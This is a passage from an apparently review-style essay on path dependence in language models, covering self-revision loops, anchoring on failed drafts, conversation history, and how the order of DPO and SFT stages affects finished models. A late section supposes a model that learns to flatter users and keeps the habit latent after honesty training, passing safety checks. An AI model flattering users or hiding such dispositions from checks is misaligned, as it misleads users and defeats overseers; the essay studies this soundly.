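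This is useful evidence that a quirk of the revisions can carry over into the finished model, though Zhang did not retrain on cleaned data to confirm the cause. An order effect that appeared in most revisions could presumably carry over in the same way, but one that pushed different answers in different directions would be harder for the model to learn.

### Does repeated revision erase the starting point?

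If a model strongly prefers a certain kind of text, repeated revision might lead to that kind of text from any draft, and the order of the early steps would then hardly matter. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this process, which they call textual relaxation. They had GPT-5.5 revise 50 machine-learning abstracts ten times each, with the same instructions every time.

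The size of each change was the smallest number of character edits needed to turn one version into the next, divided by the length of the longer version. A text counted as approximately stable once two revisions in a row each changed less than 2% of it and altered its word count by less than 3%. All 50 abstracts became approximately stable, on average after one to three rounds. With the sampling temperature at zero, the first revision changed about 6% of the text and the tenth changed 0.03%.

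At the default temperature, the average change closely followed the curve

change = 0.0585 e^(−0.923t) + 0.0070

where t counts the rounds from zero. The exponential part shrinks by about 60% per round. The constant means that the model keeps altering about 0.7% of the text, mostly small matters of wording or punctuation. Wu and colleagues suggest stopping when the changes stay below a small threshold. In a sample of ten abstracts, an AI judge preferred the tenth revision to both the original and the first revision every time.

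But revisions that start from different drafts may stop at different texts. In the earlier two-weight example, training stopped at different solutions depending on where it started, and a model may similarly accept many versions of an abstract. Wu and colleagues used only one starting draft per abstract, so their experiment can't show whether different drafts would reach the same text.

Their figures suggest that very different drafts would not converge. The changes over ten rounds add up to about 17%, and the final text may be closer to the original than that because some edits undo others. If two drafts of an abstract differed in half of their characters, and each changed by at most 17%, they could not become identical. The instructions also told GPT-5.5 to leave good sentences alone and avoid unnecessary paraphrasing, which favours staying close to the starting draft. Looser instructions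 might produce more convergence. The direct test would be to revise two drafts of the same abstract separately and measure whether the distance between them shrinks.

The revision loop in Constitutional AI may never settle, because its instructions change every round. A text that has stopped changing under a privacy principle may change again under a helpfulness principle.

A model can stop changing a text that still contains errors. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to meet requirements that a program could check, such as an exact word count or a particular word in a particular place. After each attempt, the program listed every remaining error, and the model had up to eight revisions to fix them. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 99.8% of cases, Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%, and Qwen3 1.7B in 17.4%. In 79–90% of the failed runs, depending on the type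 of requirement, the model repeated an earlier text exactly. About 50–70% of failed runs ended with three identical versions in a row. A rule that ends revision when the text stops changing would have accepted these versions as finished.

### When the first draft holds a model back

A model can do worse when it works from a bad first draft than when it starts again. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) tested this with small coding models on 378 programming tasks. When a program failed its tests, the model got up to eight more attempts in one of four conditions. In the first, it saw only the original task. The second added the failed program and a notice that it was wrong, the third added the test results, and the fourth also required the model to write a diagnosis of the failure. A task counted as solved if any attempt passed.

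| Qwen2.5-Coder | Task only | Failed program | With test results | With diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3B | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7B | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

The two smaller models did best when they started over. For the 7B model, the differences were not statistically significant. At every size, giving the model test results made no detectable difference compared with only telling it that it had failed.

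Verma calls the cause anchoring, because models that saw their failed program mostly made small edits to it. Between 33% and 68% of their retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2–14% when they saw only the task. These repeats waste attempts. For example, if each fresh attempt has a 10% chance of success, eight fresh attempts have a 57% chance of producing at least one success. If five of the eight are copies of a failure, that chance falls to 27%.

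Verma tested whether a longer prompt was distracting the models by adding solutions to other tasks. This made no detectable difference, so the harm seems to come from the models seeing their own failed attempt.

The penalty for showing a model its failed program was smaller for models that more often succeeded on the first try. Across six setups from two model families, the correlation between first-try success rate and the effect of showing the failed program was 0.96. The weakest model lost 13.8 percentage points and the strongest lost 1.9. Verma argues that a better model's failed draft is closer to being right, so copying it does less harm. Results from six small models can't establish a rule for today's much stronger ones, but if Verma is right, those models would probably still be vulnerable on problems where their first approach is badly wrong.

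A small result from Jiang and colleagues also suggests that a model may find its own mistakes particularly hard to correct. On 240 tasks that required an exact word count, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 76% of the time when revising its own drafts and 81–85% when revising drafts by three other models. Those three models also did better with Llama's drafts than with their own, though for two of them the difference was small. If some drafts had simply been easier to fix, Llama and the other models should have done better with the same ones.

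### Same draft, different history

In many applications, the model sees the whole conversation when it revises, including its earlier drafts. Jiang and colleagues separated the effect of this history from that of the current draft. They took runs in which a model had started repeating itself and continued each one twice from the same draft and list of errors, once with the earlier drafts and feedback and once without them.

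Removing the history raised the chance of writing something new in the next revision by 42 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 points for GLM-4 9B. The new texts also tended to be closer to the required length. But most runs that escaped the repetition still failed the task, and the share of runs that eventually succeeded rose by only 11 points for Llama, to 21.7%, and 5 points for GLM, to 8.3%.

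The effect was also inconsistent across nine other combinations of model and task, where removing the history changed the chance of writing something new by −61 to +36 points. Final success changed by −1 to +6 points in eight of the nine, and the ninth had only 11 cases. So the same draft and feedback can lead to different next revisions depending on what came before, which is path dependence in the strict sense, but the effect on final success was much smaller.

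*In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared revisions that used the full conversation history with revisions that used only the latest answer and feedback. Models filled in grids for logic puzzles, and the feedback named some of the wrong cells. With the full history, models preserved correct cells better, but two of the three became worse at correcting wrong cells that the feedback had not mentioned. Choi and colleagues suspect that models copy more from earlier answers when the conversation contains more of them, which preserves both good and bad content.

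The proposed alternative is to edit the model's answer directly. An editor corrects the first mistake, deletes whatever depended on it, and lets the model continue from there. The corrected answer replaces the original, so the mistake is no longer in the text the model reads. In the main tests, GPT-5-mini made the edits, using feedback from an AI that had access to the correct solution.

On a set of hard mathematics problems, Qwen2.5 7B solved 86.2% after the last round of ordinary feedback and 92.8% with direct editing. To find out why, the researchers also tried keeping the old conversation and sending the edited answer as a new message. The model then solved 85.8%, so the edits alone did not help. On difficult science questions, Gemma 3 4B reached 27.0% with ordinary feedback, 51.6% with the edited answer as a message, and 53.2% with direct editing. The edits accounted for nearly all of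 Gemma's gain, some of which may have come from a stronger model writing part of the answer.

In a user study, 15 people who had written papers in English used both direct editing and ordinary feedback to improve summaries of papers they knew. They found direct editing less tiring and were more satisfied with its results. They rated a mixture of the two highest, and several described using ordinary feedback to restructure a text and then direct edits to polish it.

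### The same request reached by different conversations

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's answer depends on how the user arrived at a request. In one example, a user is working out the cost of four bags, asks about buying two instead, and then goes back to four. The correct answer is the same as if the user had never mentioned two. The researchers built 414 tasks in mathematics, coding, database queries and software commands, and ran them on eight models.

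| How the model received the same request | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| In one message | 91.7% |
| In one message, with a change proposed and rejected | 84.2% |
| Over several messages | 55.4% |
| Over several messages, with two clarifying questions | 51.0% |
| Over several messages, with a change proposed and rejected | 47.4% |

Spreading the request over several messages causes by far the largest drop. The model replies to each message, so its early replies are based on incomplete information. Those replies stay in the conversation, where they may act like a bad first draft.

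The difference between the last two rows, 3.6 points, is the best estimate of the effect of a rejected proposal. Length can't explain it, because both conversations contain two extra user messages about the same detail. When a model solved a task in the plain conversation but failed after a rejected proposal, its answer contained the rejected content about 60% of the time. The model seems to have assumed that the user wanted what they had mentioned.

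The averages combine very different results from individual models. When the request was spread over several messages, a rejected proposal lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy from 48.8% to 30.2%, but Claude Sonnet 5's only from 61.1% to 58.2%. Claude Sonnet 5 did worse after the clarifying questions, at 54.1%, so the rejected proposal was not unusually harmful for this model.

The effect grew as the conversation went on. In an extended test on four models, four rejected proposals lowered accuracy by 20.8 points on average, compared with 8.1 points for four clarifications. Adding neutral clarifications after a single rejected proposal did not restore accuracy, and four of them lowered it by another 2.7 points.

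Chen and colleagues partly reduced the problem through training. They trained a model on the full conversation while a frozen copy of the same model, which saw only the final request in one message, evaluated each word of the trained model's answer. Across four models, this raised average accuracy over the different kinds of conversation from 40.3% to 51.1%, still far below what most models achieve with a single message.

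### When to restart and when to revise

The case for revising depends on how often a model is right the first time. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had 29 models reconsider their answers without any new information. If a is the share of first answers that are correct, R the share of wrong answers that revision corrects and H the share of correct answers that it spoils, then

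change in accuracy = (1 − a)R − aH

Revision improves accuracy only when a model's starting accuracy is below R/(R + H), where R is the share of its wrong answers that it corrects and H is the share of its correct answers that it spoils. On school mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and spoiled 19.1% of its correct ones, so the threshold was about 65%. Revision raised its accuracy from 17.4% to 43.0%. A model with the same two rates and a starting accuracy of 80% would have lost about 8 percentage points.

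On yes-or-no reading questions, where most models started with high accuracy, revising every answer made 20 of 28 models less accurate. Instructions that pushed models harder to change their answers increased introduced errors more than corrections. *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that ordinary models could be less accurate after critiquing their own solutions than when answering directly, while the reasoning model o1-mini improved.

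Zhang also tried predicting from the first answer whether to revise it. This worked well for Qwen2.5 7B on the reading questions, where accuracy was 80.8% without revision, 72.3% with revision every time and 86.0% with selective revision. In another case, selective revision left accuracy at 56.1%, while revising every time would have raised it to 83.7%. These results are exploratory because the records don't show whether the predictors were always tested on separate data.

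Specific feedback makes revision more attractive, but a model may not act on that feedback. In *Seq@K* (2026), 44% of 842 revisions addressed all of the feedback, 34% addressed some of it and 22% addressed none. If the draft is mostly right and the feedback names a particular fault, revising keeps the good parts. The results of Choi and colleagues suggest that correcting the fault in the text works better than describing it in another message.

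A fresh attempt makes more sense when the whole approach is wrong or the model has started repeating itself. Jiang and colleagues found that, among runs still unsolved after four revisions, those with more repetition were much less likely to succeed later, even allowing for how close the current text was to meeting the requirements. Removing the history but keeping the draft often didn't rescue them. When the problem is a long conversation full of abandoned ideas, the user can instead put everything that still applies into one message. Chen and colleagues' accuracy figures suggest that this could help a great deal.

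Starting again also requires a way to recognise the better answer. Verma's models had tests that showed whether a program worked, so only one of eight attempts had to succeed. A developer revising answers under a constitution has no such test and would probably use an AI judge to choose between attempts. The developer would probably also leave earlier scores out of the judge's prompt to avoid anchoring it.

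## Training runs that reverse the order of objectives

In the experiments below, researchers reverse the order of two training stages that use the same method and differ only in their objective or data. Swapping a DPO stage with a GRPO stage would change the method as well. Several of these experiments use DPO, whose reference model strongly affects whether order matters.

### The DPO loss and its moving reference

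Each DPO training example contains a prompt x, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l. If π(y | x) is the probability that the model writes answer y, the loss for one example is

loss = −log σ(βh)

where

h = log [π(y_w | x) / π(y_l | x)] − log [π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]

The first term of h is the model's current preference for y_w over y_l, and the second is the reference model's preference. So h measures how far training has moved the model's preference from the reference model's. The constant β sets how large h must be before the loss becomes small.

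Training pushes on each pair in proportion to σ(−βh). At the start of a stage, the model and the reference are the same, so h is 0 and σ(−βh) is 0.5. With β = 0.3, σ(−βh) falls to about 0.18 once h reaches 5.

Sequential DPO normally uses each stage's starting model as the reference, so h resets to 0 at every stage, even for pairs whose preference has already moved a long way. If the second dataset contains pairs like those in the first, their gradient weight rises from 0.18 back to 0.5, and the second stage moves the preference further.

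In theory, this moving reference can make the order of the stages irrelevant. Suppose two groups of people compare answers A and B. In the first group, 75% of judgments favour A, and in the second, 40% do. With many judgments, the DPO loss is lowest when σ(βh) equals the share that favours A. The first group's data therefore shift βh by log 3, or about 1.10, and the second group's by log (2/3), or about −0.41. Because the reference moves, the second shift starts where the first ended, so the total is about 0.69 in either order.

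If both stages instead used the original model as their reference, each would train the model toward its own total. Training to convergence would end at −0.41 with the second group last and at 1.10 with the first group last. The two cases resemble the earlier Bayesian examples, in which a rater either weighed a new opinion as evidence or just adopted it.

*Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) proves that, for DPO and several related methods, the optimal model doesn't depend on the order of the data sources. The loss depends on the model only through its ratio to the reference, so the best ratio is the same for any reference. Each data source therefore multiplies an answer's probability by its own fixed factor, apart from a rescaling that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and these factors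 can be multiplied in any order.

The proof assumes that every stage reaches a unique minimum of its loss, but real DPO training usually doesn't. When each pair has only one label, the loss keeps falling as h grows, so it has no minimum, and the result depends on when training stops.

### Two objectives in both orders

In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on four datasets. From each dataset they took two objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and trained on them in both orders. After every stage, they scored held-out pairs for both objectives. The margin is the average of βh, and the accuracy is the share of pairs for which h is positive. They always scored with the original model as the reference, so that model has a margin of 0 and an accuracy of 50% by definition.

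In their experiments on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, harmlessness training raised the harmlessness margin to 0.925, and later helpfulness training cut it to 0.707, a fall of 23.6%. In the other order, helpfulness training raised the helpfulness margin to 0.731, and later harmlessness training cut it to 0.228, a fall of 68.8%.

These percentages measure the second stage's effect on the first objective, not the difference between the two finished models. Harmlessness training lowered the helpfulness margin by almost the same amount whether it came first (0.508) or second (0.503). So most of the 68.8% loss comes from harmlessness training itself rather than its place in the sequence.

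The next table compares the finished models. "Alone" is the accuracy after training on that objective and nothing else.

| Dataset and objective | Alone | Trained first of two | Trained last of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness | 67.0% | 61.4% | 59.7% |
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness | 66.1% | 55.4% | 57.8% |
| HelpSteer2, verbosity | 86.1% | 80.1% | 83.9% |
| HelpSteer2, coherence | 66.0% | 57.0% | 59.8% |
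| PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness | 95.6% | 95.9% | 95.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness | 67.3% | 57.4% | 58.7% |
| UltraFeedback, instruction following | 85.1% | 87.8% | 87.9% |
| UltraFeedback, honesty | 82.4% | 84.1% | 86.0% |

Models scored higher on six of the eight objectives when they learned them last, but the average advantage over all eight was only 1.3 percentage points. On HH-RLHF, the model that learned harmlessness first scored slightly higher on both harmlessness and helpfulness. Bhandari and colleagues list a single random seed and scored between 422 and 1,000 pairs per objective, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

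Adding a second objective affected scores more than the order of training did. Coherence, PKU-SafeRLHF helpfulness, and both HH-RLHF objectives each lost between 5.6 and 10.7 points compared with training on that objective alone, whichever order was used.

Some objectives did not decline. Harmlessness in PKU-SafeRLHF stayed above 95% in both orders, probably because many of its pairs contrast a refusal with a clearly unsafe answer, which gives a strong, simple signal. In UltraFeedback, training on either objective improved the other. Honesty training alone raised instruction following to 85.8%, about as high as instruction-following training did, so the two sets of pairs seem to reward mostly the same answers.

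Margins and accuracies can also move in opposite directions. When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness accuracy fell from 67.3% to 57.4% while the average margin rose from 0.622 to 1.230. A few large gains can cause this. If six pairs have a margin of 3 and four have a margin of −1, the average is 1.4 but the accuracy is only 60%.

After harmlessness training on HH-RLHF, only 39.3% of helpfulness pairs improved, and the largest losses were in the quarter of pairs where the model's preference had been strongest. On UltraFeedback, about 80% of pairs improved, and those with the strongest preferences gained the most.

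### Gradients at right angles

If two objectives conflict directly, a training step that improves one should worsen the other. Bhandari and colleagues tested for this by measuring the cosine between the two objectives' gradients during the second stage. A cosine of −1 means the gradients point in opposite directions, +1 means they point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. In all eight runs, the average cosine was between −0.007 and +0.028. The researchers conclude that direct conflict is probably not the main cause of the losses, and suggest indirect causes such as drift or a difference in signal strength.

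The cosines are weaker evidence against conflict than they appear. A gradient from a small batch depends on the quirks of those examples, so two such gradients can look unrelated even when the averages over all the data conflict. The effects of a slight conflict can also add up over the 281 steps of an HH-RLHF stage. Even when the gradients don't conflict, order can matter through curvature, as the gradient commutator shows.

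A second measurement is even less informative. The researchers trained only a LoRA adapter, with about 1% as many parameters as the model, and found that the second stage's changes to it were at right angles to its state after the first stage. But half of an adapter's matrices start with random values. With the usual settings, an adapter of this size has an initial length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) of about 48.9, and the lengths after the first stage were between 48.8 and 49.4. The test therefore mostly compared the second stage's changes with random starting values, which would be almost at right angles to those changes for any pair of objectives.

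### Two blocks or one shuffle

Order made a much larger difference in an experiment with SFT. In *A Helps B While B Hurts A*, Siboni and Rostami (2026) trained models on two types of question, A and B, and tested them on a third. GPT-5-mini had generated the questions and answers from neuroscience papers. They presented the same training examples in three arrangements: A then B, B then A, or both shuffled together. The experiment included 99 training runs, with three seeds for each arrangement, mostly on Qwen3 4B.

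The clearest result came from training models on definitions and on critiques of research methods, then testing them on questions that require combining two pieces of evidence. An 8-billion-parameter model was 9.6 percentage points more accurate when it trained on definitions last than when it trained on critiques last. With shuffled data, its accuracy was 7.8 points below the better order and only about 2 points above the worse one. The gap between the two orders was similar, at 8.2 points, in a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

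The order may matter because training on definitions last recovers some of the accuracy lost by training on critiques. In other runs from the same study, replacing an average type of training question with critiques lowered accuracy on the two-evidence questions by 9 to 12 points, while replacing it with definitions raised accuracy.

The learning rate in these runs shrank towards zero, so the last block got smaller updates and had less influence. With a constant learning rate, the gap between the orders grew from 9.6 to 15.1 points. A developer who saw a small order effect under a shrinking learning rate might therefore see a larger one after changing the schedule.

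Siboni and Rostami had recorded a rule for predicting the better order. They estimated how much each type of question helps or hurts the target when it is part of a mixture. The more helpful type should come last, and the gain should be half the difference between the two estimates. For definitions and critiques on the 4B model, the rule predicted a gain of 8.3 points, close to the 9.6 they measured.

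The rule worked for only one of the five pairs of question types in the main test. Three pairs showed no clear effect, and the fifth showed the opposite effect, with accuracy 5.5 points lower when the more helpful type came last. The researchers had also chosen three pairs as placebos, but two of these had large predicted effects, and one of the two also reversed. The measured effect sizes contradicted the rule in several cases as well. How much a type of data helps in a mixture is therefore a poor guide to where it should go in a sequence.

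The test could reliably detect only effects of about 2 points or more, so the unclear pairs may have smaller order effects. An automatic rule counted an answer as correct if it was similar enough to a reference answer written by GPT-5-mini, so part of the 9.6-point gap could come from a change in how the model phrases its answers.

### Order differences the size of retraining noise

Tamine and colleagues tested whether their order-independence result holds approximately in real training. They split UltraFeedback into nine sources by where the prompts came from, such as ShareGPT conversations or TruthfulQA questions. They trained four models, from SmolLM with 135 million parameters to Phi-3.5-mini, on three, six or nine sources in sequence. They used three orders for each set of sources, one of them the exact reverse of another. The main tests used IPO, a relative of DPO whose loss is lowest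 at a finite value of h. Tests of DPO on the two smallest models gave similar results.

To compare two finished models, the researchers calculated each model's log-probability gap between the better and the worse answer in 512 held-out pairs. They then averaged the absolute difference between the two models' gaps across the pairs. To measure retraining noise, they made the same comparison among three models trained in the same order with different seeds.

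In every case, the difference between two orders was at most twice the retraining noise. A difference equal to the noise would mean that changing the order matters no more than changing the seed. A difference of twice the noise would be a real order effect, with the order itself contributing about 1.7 times the noise if the effects of order and seed are independent. The results rule out large order effects in these runs, but not moderate ones.

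### Why the studies seem to disagree

Some of the disagreement disappears when the studies are compared on the same question. The proof by Tamine and colleagues predicts that the effects of two DPO stages simply add up, which can be checked using the margins published by Bhandari and colleagues. The runs that began with each kind of training show its effect on each objective, starting from the original model. The table adds the two effects and compares the sum with the finished models.

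| Dataset and objective | Sum of separate effects | Trained first of two | Trained last of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| HelpSteer2, verbosity | 3.69 | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| HelpSteer2, coherence | 0.92 | 0.72 | 1.02 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness | 15.39 | 16.93 | 13.18 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness | 1.38 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
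| UltraFeedback, instruction following | 14.35 | 15.11 | 15.75 |
| UltraFeedback, honesty | 12.80 | 13.11 | 13.57 |

All 16 final margins are within about 27% of the sum, and most are much closer. For helpfulness on HH-RLHF, simple addition gives a predicted fall of about 70% after harmlessness training, and the actual fall was 68.8%. A later stage can therefore reverse much of an earlier stage's effect even when the order hardly affects the finished model.

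The SFT result is harder to reconcile with order independence, but SFT has no reference model. Its loss is lowest when the model reproduces the example answers, regardless of where the model started. Training on a second source therefore pulls the model towards that source's answers instead of adding a fixed shift, much as in the earlier one-weight example, where the last objective determined the result. This explanation is untested, and it doesn't account for the pairs of question types that showed no clear effect or the opposite effect.

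The choice of data probably matters too. The nine sources in the noise comparison had different prompts, but the same scoring system picked the better and worse answers in all of them, and no source was designed to reward what another penalised. Definitions and critiques, by contrast, had opposite effects on the test questions. Repeating the noise comparison on HH-RLHF, where each objective harms the other, would be a more demanding test of order independence.

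Model size is a less likely explanation. The definitions-and-critiques effect was about as large at 1.7 billion parameters as at 8 billion, and Phi-3.5-mini, which showed no large order effect, is between those sizes. Order effects might still be harder to detect in small models if their results vary more between seeds, since the noise comparison divides by that variation. None of the reversal experiments used a model with more than about 8 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about the largest models.

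The two DPO studies also measured the probabilities of existing answers rather than what the models write, and h can rise even as the preferred answer becomes less likely. Suppose the preferred and rejected answers each start with a probability of 10%, and training lowers them to 5% and 1%. The pair now counts as a success, but the model is half as likely to write the preferred answer, and most of the lost probability has gone to answers that nobody has judged. Two models with the same margins could therefore behave quite differently in conversation.

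### Joint training and replay

The simplest way to avoid choosing an order is to mix all the data and train once. Tamine and colleagues compared this with sequential training on their smallest model. The results of the two methods differed by 1.2 to 1.4 times the retraining noise. The resulting models ranked 1.3% of held-out pairs differently with three sources and 3.0% with nine.

Joint and sequential training can give different results even in theory. In the earlier example, mixing equal numbers of judgments from the two groups gives a 57.5% preference for A and a shift of 0.30, while training on the groups in sequence gives a shift of 0.69. Joint training averages the two groups, while sequential training with a moving reference adds their effects. If both groups preferred A 75% of the time, sequential training would shift the model toward A twice as far as either group's data supports.

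Mixing also keeps any harmful data in the training set. Siboni and Rostami found that an equal mixture of all seven available question types raised Qwen3 32B's accuracy on the two-evidence questions from 20% to only 22%. A mixture that left out critiques and two other types reached 34%. Removing the data that cause interference may help more than finding the best point in training to use them.

Joint training also requires all the data at the start, but developers often collect new preferences after they have trained a model. They can then use replay, which mixes some earlier data into the new stage. Meta did this when it returned older answers to the Llama 2 training data, and the experiments in which models also trained towards their own previous versions used a related method. Both methods seemed to preserve earlier skills. Neither project tested whether the finished model depended less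 on the order of the stages, which would require running both orders with and without replay.

### Adding objectives one at a time

Another approach is to introduce objectives gradually and keep the earlier ones active. *STAGE* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this in reinforcement learning on 15 objectives, including creativity, accuracy and helpfulness, scored by an AI judge. A short trial run with all 15 identifies the hard objectives, whose scores rise slowly or fluctuate. Training then begins with the hardest objective and adds the next one when recent scores on the active objectives are close to their best so far, or when a time limit runs out.

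Curriculum methods more often begin with easy material. Curri-DPO, which Tong and colleagues cite, trains on easier pairs of answers first. Starting with the hardest objectives gives them the most training, because each objective stays active once added. The first is active in all 15 stages and the last in only one. Comparing hard-first and easy-first schedules would therefore test the amount of training on each objective as well as the order.

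Across 16 benchmarks, STAGE scored an average of 44.8 with Qwen3 0.6B and 62.9 with Llama 3 8B, more than 5 points above the best alternative in each case. The alternatives included adapted versions of Curri-DPO and of a method that trains on objectives one at a time, in forward and reverse order. STAGE differs from these in several ways, including how it weights the objectives, so its lead alone isn't evidence that hard-first order helps. Small changes to the order in the middle of the sequence made little difference.

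### Separate directions for each objective

*OrthAlign* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tries to stop later training from overwriting earlier training by restricting the directions in which weights can change. The method first trains an adapter on one objective, such as harmlessness, then uses singular value decomposition to break the adapter's change to each layer into separate directions, ranked by strength. The strongest directions carry most of what the model learned about harmlessness. In the next stage, the method projects each update onto some of the weakest directions, which removes any part that would change the strongest ones.

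The developer must decide how many weak directions to open up. Opening more gives the new objective more room but puts the old one at greater risk. In one test, harmlessness fell from 93.8% to 81.3% as the number rose from 12 to 26, while helpfulness changed little beyond 14. Lin and colleagues choose the number automatically by artificially strengthening the weak directions and checking how much the harmlessness reward drops.

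The projection seems to protect the first objective. After ordinary DPO on SafeRLHF and then HelpSteer2, the model gave harmless answers to 71.2% of harmful requests and won 60.2% of helpfulness comparisons. With the projection, these figures rose to 93.8% and 65.7%. AI judges scored the model's written answers, so both figures measure behaviour more directly than DPO margins do.

The researchers also reversed the order, this time using UltraFeedback for helpfulness:

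| Training with OrthAlign | Harmless answers | Helpfulness wins | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 88.07% | 71.12% | 79.59% |
| Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 92.69% | 61.87% | 77.27% |

In Lin and colleagues' comparison, each objective did better when it came last. Putting harmlessness last raised its score by 4.6 points and lowered helpfulness by 9.3. They describe the method as robust to training order because the averages are similar, but the averages don't show this trade-off. The paper reports no repeated runs for this comparison, so run-to-run noise could account for some of the differences. Elsewhere, it gives a helpfulness score of 69.93% for what appears to be the same harmlessness-first setup, which differs by 1.2 points from the score in this comparison.

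The mathematical guarantee behind *OrthAlign* assumes that the protected directions contain everything that affects harmlessness to a first approximation, and it limits the remaining damage only for small updates. It restricts how the second stage can affect the first objective, but the first stage has already changed the model, and the directions it used determine which ones are left for the second.

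## Training runs that test whether later training erases earlier training

Suppose a model learns early in training to flatter its users, and its developer then trains it on examples of honest criticism. The new training might remove the habit, or the model might behave well while the old habit remains easy to revive. Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, asked more generally how much a finished model depends on the details of its training. They used "path dependence" broadly, to include even differences between runs that vary only in their random seed. They were mostly agnostic about the answer and hoped others would run experiments.

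### Reasons to expect each answer

A circuit is a group of connected weights in a network that does a particular job, and circuits that form early in training could affect which ones form later. Once an early circuit handles part of a task well enough, training has little error left to correct, so a better circuit for the same job may never develop. A complicated skill may also need several parts that are useless on their own, in which case it can form only if earlier training happened to produce some of them.

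But the effects of early training could also disappear. Networks sometimes reorganise abruptly late in training, when a general circuit replaces many cruder ones. If one way of solving a task is far better than the others, most training histories may lead to it. Large networks may also have many paths between good solutions, so a model need not stay at the first one it reaches.

If path dependence is strong, developers could learn a lot about the finished model from a safety check halfway through training. Early corrections would probably last, but so would early flaws, and two companies with slightly different training procedures could end up with quite different models. If path dependence is weak, later training could fix a bad early disposition, but it could also destroy a good one just before the end of training, after the model had passed its safety checks.

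Commenters on the post disagreed. One would have bet on almost no path dependence, because training results replicate so well. Another replied to Hebbar and Hubinger that some training processes probably depend on their path and others don't. This commenter also pointed out that path dependence is much easier to prove than to rule out. One lasting difference proves it, but ruling it out would require showing that two models behave alike on practically every input.

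### Teaching a model a mixture of opinions

The experiments in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* used survey questions whose majority answers differed between two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans. For each pair of groups, the researchers made eleven training sets with the same questions, raising the share of answers from the first group from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on data from pairs of groups that differed in party, education or religion.

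Their agreement score measures which group a model sides with:

agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

Here n₁ is the number of questions on which the model gives the first group's majority answer, and n₂ is the number on which it gives the second group's. A score of 0.5 means the model matches each group's majority answer equally often. Amplification is the amount by which the score overshoots the mixture in the training data. If 70% of the training answers are Democratic and the model's agreement score is 0.85, the amplification is 15 percentage points.

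The next table shows the published results, averaged over the three models and three pairs of groups, for questions that the training data covered in different wording.

| Training sequence | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| SFT | 15.4 |
| SFT, DPO | 16.5 |
| SFT, GRPO | 8.9 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 4.4 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 12.9 |

Reversing DPO and GRPO made a large difference, and ending with DPO gave more amplification in eight of the nine combinations of model and group pair. Only the last stage used an imbalanced mixture, so the reversal also changed which method trained the model on the imbalanced answers. Part of the gap must therefore reflect how each method responds to an imbalance.

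DPO should greatly exaggerate an imbalance in the judgments. If 70% of them favour one answer and β is 0.1, the value the researchers used, DPO's loss is lowest when h is about 8.5. A model that started out undecided would then favour the majority answer by almost 5,000 to 1.

A cleaner test of whether earlier training matters keeps the final GRPO stage and its data fixed and varies the training before it. Adding a balanced DPO stage before GRPO cut the average amplification from 11.7 to 3.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B and from 12.8 to 4.0 for OLMo 2 7B, but raised it from 2.1 to 5.6 for Qwen3 8B. On the party questions, Llama's amplification fell by 11 points, compared with a standard deviation of less than 3 points across three seeds at a given mixture. Qwen's increase is small enough to be noise.

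The researchers suggest that DPO makes a model too confident to learn much from GRPO. GRPO samples eight answers to each question, and if they are all the same, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. If a model picks one of two options with 60% probability, all eight answers match about 2% of the time. At 95% probability, they match about two-thirds of the time.

### Can balanced data remove a preference?

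The researchers then gave Llama a preference and tried to remove it. They trained eleven versions with SFT on the different party mixtures, which produced agreement scores from 0.00 to 0.99. They trained each version further on every mixture. The table shows the further training needed to bring the two most extreme versions back to neutral, a score between 0.4 and 0.6.

| Further training | Model first trained only on Republican answers | Model first trained only on Democratic answers |
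|---|---|---|
| SFT | Neutral with 50% Democratic answers | Neutral with 50% Democratic answers |
| DPO | Neutral with 70% | Switches sides between 40% and 30% |
| GRPO | Still Republican with 100% | Neutral with 0–20% |

Balanced SFT erased the preference, while balanced DPO left it largely in place. This may be because, with a 50–50 mixture, SFT pulls every model towards 50–50, whereas DPO's loss depends on how far the model has shifted since the start of the stage and is lowest when the shift is zero.

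The same reasoning fits the 70% figure. If DPO ran until its loss stopped falling, a 60% Democratic mixture would shift h by about 4.1 and a 70% mixture by about 8.5. A model that favoured Republican answers by 1,000 to 1 starts at h = −6.9, so it would still favour them after the 60% mixture but would favour Democratic answers after the 70% mixture.

The SFT runs also used a learning rate 40 times as high as the DPO and GRPO runs, so larger updates may explain some of SFT's greater ability to erase earlier training. Learning rates aren't directly comparable between methods, and DPO did change the model when the data were lopsided enough. Still, the experiment would be more convincing if the researchers had repeated it with updates of similar size.

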